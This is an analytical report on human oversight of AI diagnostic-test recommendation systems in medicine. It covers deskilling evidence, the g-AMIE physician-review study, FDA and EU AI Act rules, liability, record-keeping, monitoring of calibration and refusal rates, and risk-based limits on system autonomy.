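Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied bowel examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it for other patients. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the decline. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from thinking of a missing diagnosis, and the two may decline at different rates.

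Experience seems to offer some protection against bad advice. Very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did better than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced the benefit. The physicians who gain most from a system may therefore be the least able to catch its errors. Trainees who let a system propose every test might never get the experience they need to question it.

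In the three-disease example, the system was confidently wrong about 168 patients with a clot. If physicians thought of a clot in half of those cases, they would miss 84. If they lost some of that skill and thought of it in only a third, they would miss 112, even though the system's error rate had not changed.

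## What does effective oversight require?

In most of these designs, a physician approves each test. Approval protects the patient only if the physician can recognize a bad proposal and stop it. To do so, the physician needs time to consider the proposal, information the system did not select, enough competence to disagree, and authority to refuse without penalty.

### Four conditions in a busy emergency department

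Suppose an emergency physician looks after 20 patients in an eight-hour shift, and the system proposes three tests for each. Reviewing all 60 proposals would take two hours at two minutes each. Spending ten seconds on each would cut the total to ten minutes, but would only give the physician time to see that a test sounds plausible. One physician in the SepsisLab interviews already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (Yen, Epling and colleagues, 2026) links errors of judgement to short consultations, staff shortages and noise. If the system made only one proposal per patient, the physician could spend six minutes on each in the same two hours.

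Emergency physicians can talk to the patient and examine them, which gives them information the system may not have. In the earlier example, where the system left lung clots off its list, a swollen calf could make the physician think of a clot. But a physician who reads only the system's summary has no independent information to check its proposal against.

The reviewer's competence depends on who is on duty. At night the reviewer may be a trainee, and in the experiments described earlier, inexperienced physicians were often the most easily misled. The hospital can require the reviewer to call a senior colleague before a risky test, but that takes up two people's time.

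A physician may have the formal right to refuse a proposed test and still face consequences for refusing. Yen and colleagues list pressure from superiors and fear of legal consequences among the influences on diagnosis. The software can also discourage refusal, though less strongly, if approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation. A short menu of reasons, such as "patient declined" or "would not change treatment", would make refusing almost as easy as approving.

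### g-AMIE

Separating the review from the patient's visit can give the reviewer more time. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* with g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE with added restrictions. g-AMIE interviews patients by text but must not give individual advice, such as a likely diagnosis or a test recommendation. A physician later reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient.

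The system has three parts, all based on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first takes the patient's history, drafts a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions to narrow it down, and has the patient check a summary. The second checks every reply for individual advice and rewrites any reply that contains it. The third writes a clinical note, with an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The reviewing physician sees the note and message beside the full transcript and can edit both before either sending the message or requesting a follow-up consultation.

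A laboratory that runs clinical examinations wrote the study's 60 scenarios for patient actors, based on conditions the researchers had chosen. British guidance expects physician associates to handle the conditions in half of the scenarios independently, but not those in the other half. An actor played each scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary-care physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write notes. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 others rated the results.

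| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Recommended next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
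| Overall quality rated favourably after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A language model, not a physician, scored the leading diagnoses and the next steps. The human groups were also doing an unfamiliar task without training, so the table is weak evidence of how well they treat patients in a clinic.

Physicians took about 40% less time to review a g-AMIE case than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This is only a rough estimate because it compares two separate studies. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took slightly longer than reviewing a case from either human group, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes.

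The physicians' edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. They made its diagnoses worse in 13 scenarios (21.7%) and better in at most 4 (6.7%), whereas edits improved 12 of the early-career physicians' cases and 10 of the other group's. Edits also tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse, although they improved its plans for follow-up. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the reviewers lacked training and may have had different priorities from the raters. If their priorities did differ, some of the apparent harm was only a difference of opinion.

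Review did help with factual errors. One of g-AMIE's notes left out the patient's upper right abdominal pain and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the reviewers consistently corrected such errors, which a reader can find by comparing the note with the transcript. Finding a question that g-AMIE should have asked is harder, because the transcript contains only the answers to the questions it did ask.

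The reviewers couldn't examine the patient or ask their own questions without requesting another consultation. Some said in interviews afterwards that they wanted to phone the patient, schedule tests or arrange emergency care directly. They also found the editing mentally demanding. Google's later clinic study of AMIE used live supervision, so it does not show how well delayed review works with real patients.

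### The United States

US law treats some diagnostic software as a medical device and exempts the rest. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
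3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance, which is not legally binding, on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January.

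Under FDA guidance, software that detects sepsis and raises an alert is a device. If a system tells an emergency physician to order a lactate test at once because the patient may have sepsis, it would probably be a device too. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. SepsisLab would probably also fail the first criterion, since it makes hourly predictions from vital signs and the FDA counts hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern.

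Suppose a family doctor sees a patient who has been tired for months, and the software ranks possible tests by usefulness. The FDA uses nearly the same case, a prioritized list of diagnostic tests based on the patient's symptoms, as an example of software that can be exempt. It recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language who should use the software, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also point out missing data for the individual patient. In another FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or the main reasons for its advice.

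The FDA's treatment of a system that shows only its top-ranked test is less certain. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate, according to an article in the National Law Review. For the patient with a 30% chance of disease, tests A and B could both seem appropriate, so a developer would be safer showing the ranked list.

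The boundary between urgent and unhurried decisions is also unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has not defined "time critical." The guidance gives only examples, such as a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which counts as a device. A test that a patient with possible cancer should have this week falls somewhere between urgent and unhurried.

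Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 aeronautics paper. Newer experiments do show that bad advice can mislead physicians. The evidence that time pressure makes this worse is weaker, and the tumour-cell experiment gave mixed results. Device rules can require developers to provide better evidence, but they don't give the emergency physician more time.

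### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but it would be hard to argue that a physician who has ten seconds for each proposal has the necessary support.

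The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess it. One of these laws, the Medical Device Regulation, generally requires outside assessment of software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. The sepsis system and the outpatient system would therefore probably both be high-risk in the EU, although the outpatient system could end up not being regulated as a device in the United States.

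As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet apply, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency, so a hospital program that sorted patients as well as proposing tests might have to comply by the earlier date. Medical-device law already applies to both uses.

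One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that developers could follow to show compliance. By October 2026 only one was available, on quality management. The requirements for medical devices may also change. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission will be able to limit AI Act requirements where other safety laws contain similar ones. Lawmakers went further for machinery: most of the Act will not apply directly, and requirements will be written into machinery law instead (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

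### Who is liable

In the United States, state malpractice law mainly determines who must compensate an injured patient. Neither the FDA's criteria nor the AI Act settles this. A physician is generally liable if their care fell below the standard expected of a competent colleague and this caused the harm. The system's advice can be evidence of what a competent physician would have done, but it does not set the standard.

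Suppose the system proposes a CT scan, the physician refuses, and the patient dies of a lung clot. The family would generally have to show that a competent physician would have ordered the scan and that the result would probably have saved the patient. The logged proposal helps the family because it proves the physician knew of the option, but the physician is helped by having recorded a sound reason for refusing at the time.

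If the physician orders a biopsy that the system proposed and the patient bleeds, the bleeding alone does not prove negligence. The physician who ordered the biopsy may be liable if a competent colleague would not have ordered it, and the one who performed it may be liable for poor technique or for failing to explain the risk. Following the system's advice is not a defence in itself. The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes or for using a system that it should have known was unreliable.

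A patient could also sue the developer, for example if the software counted the same finding twice and proposed a needless biopsy. In the United States the outcome is hard to predict because courts disagree on whether software is a product. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, software is a product, and the manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even without negligence. The directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. National law still governs claims against the physician or hospital.

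These rules can discourage physicians from refusing tests. A logged refusal may look damning if the patient turns out to have the disease, while few patients sue over an unnecessary blood test. The trauma study mentioned earlier showed that physicians already order many scans mainly to protect themselves. A hospital that wants honest refusals should state that it will judge each refusal by what the physician knew at the time.

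### What to record at each step

The record should show what the physician saw and did before anyone knew the result. For the patient who takes a blood thinner, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Disease 30%, no disease 70% |
| Alternatives and scores | Test B (biopsy) 0.34 bits, test A 0.24 bits |
| System's reason | B has the highest expected information gain |
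| Clinician's response | Refused B because of bleeding risk, ordered A |
| Result | A negative |
| New probabilities | Disease 5.8%, no disease 94.2% |

The system should also save the time of each entry, the software version and the data behind each proposal. Without the version, developers can't tell whether a change in performance came from a change in the patients or from a software update. If the clinician named a test before seeing the proposal, the record should include that test, because it helps show whether the advice changed what the clinician ordered. Such records also help developers avoid retraining a system on its own advice.

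A full entry contains far more than a physician needs on screen. The FDA's guidance warns against information overload and recommends showing the most relevant information first, with more detail available on request.

### What to monitor

Calibration can be good overall and poor for particular groups. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 patients an 8% probability of disease, and 80 of them have it. If half the patients are women, and 65 women and 15 men are sick, the true rates are 13% and 3%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the system would advise against treating anyone, although the rate among women is above it. Hospitals should therefore check calibration separately by sex, age, ethnicity and site, and at each stage of testing. They also need to follow up patients who had no further tests, because checking only the tested patients would bias the results.

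The yield of a test is the share of its results that change the diagnosis or treatment. It is better to compare the yield with the system's own forecast than to judge it alone, because a low yield doesn't prove a test was wasteful, as the earlier audits of blood tests showed. For the patient with a 30% chance of disease, test A should change the treatment 52% of the time. If it changed the treatment for only 20% of a large group of such patients, the system's probabilities or its figures for the test would be wrong.

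Missed diagnoses are the hardest to count. A hospital can look for patients who return within a month with a serious disease that could explain their first visit, but some patients whose disease was missed will go elsewhere or die at home. The hospital can also contact a random sample of patients whose testing stopped early. The sample must be large. If the system missed a disease in 1% of these patients, a sample of 300 would still have about a 5% chance of including no missed cases.

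The rate at which physicians refuse a system's proposals is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ji, Genchev and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 156 users of a system for assessing blood-clot risk in three Shanghai hospitals, and concludes that user acceptance is the central dimension of such a system's success. Physicians have to accept a system before it can help anyone, but a low refusal rate can mean either that the proposals are good or that physicians are too busy, too trusting or too worried about blame to refuse bad ones.

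A refusal rate does not measure how well physicians catch unsuitable proposals. Suppose two departments each receive 1,000 proposals and refuse 50, a rate of 5%. In the first, only those 50 are unsuitable. In the second, 200 are unsuitable and the physicians accept 150 of them. The g-AMIE study shows the same problem in practice. Reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, but independent raters judged that the reviewers had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

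To tell the two departments apart, a hospital could have other clinicians judge a random sample of accepted and refused proposals without knowing the first clinician's decision. It could also compare quiet and busy shifts. If clinicians refused 8% of proposals on quiet shifts but only 2% when the department was full, and the patients and proposals were much the same, the likely explanation would be a lack of time. These checks would not reveal a test that the system should have proposed but didn't, so a hospital also has to count missed diagnoses.

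### Limits by risk

Reviewing every proposal with equal care would waste attention on low-risk tests. Suppose one proposal in ten is unnecessary, an unnecessary blood test does 0.01 units of harm, and an unnecessary biopsy does 0.6. Perfect review of 100 proposals for each test would prevent 0.1 units of harm from blood tests and 6 from biopsies. A hospital could therefore give the system more autonomy where mistakes do less harm, such as letting it order a test instead of only suggesting it.

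| Test | Main direct harm | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Extra blood test on a sample already in the laboratory | Almost none | The system may order from an approved list, up to a fixed number |
| New blood draw | Discomfort, and anaemia if frequent | The system fills in the order and a clinician confirms it |
| CT scan | Radiation, and sometimes a reaction to contrast dye | The system only suggests, and the clinician records what question the scan should answer |
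| Biopsy or catheter examination | Bleeding or infection | The system only suggests, and the clinician assesses the patient independently and obtains consent |

Even the safest category of tests needs a limit on how many are ordered. If each of ten blood tests gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people, and the errors are independent, about 40% of healthy patients will have at least one false alarm. Some of them will then have a scan or biopsy that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

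The law also restricts automatic orders. In the United States, a system that orders tests by itself would probably not qualify for the exemption, because no professional reviews its recommendation first. In the EU, the radiation-protection directive 2013/59/Euratom requires that each patient's medical exposure to radiation be justified in advance, so a hospital could not simply let software order CT scans.

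A strict limit can cause harm when a test is urgent. A patient with a suspected lung clot may be in more danger from waiting for the CT scan than from its radiation. For such tests, the hospital could still leave the decision to the physician but let the system interrupt them immediately and call a second physician if the first does not answer within a few minutes.
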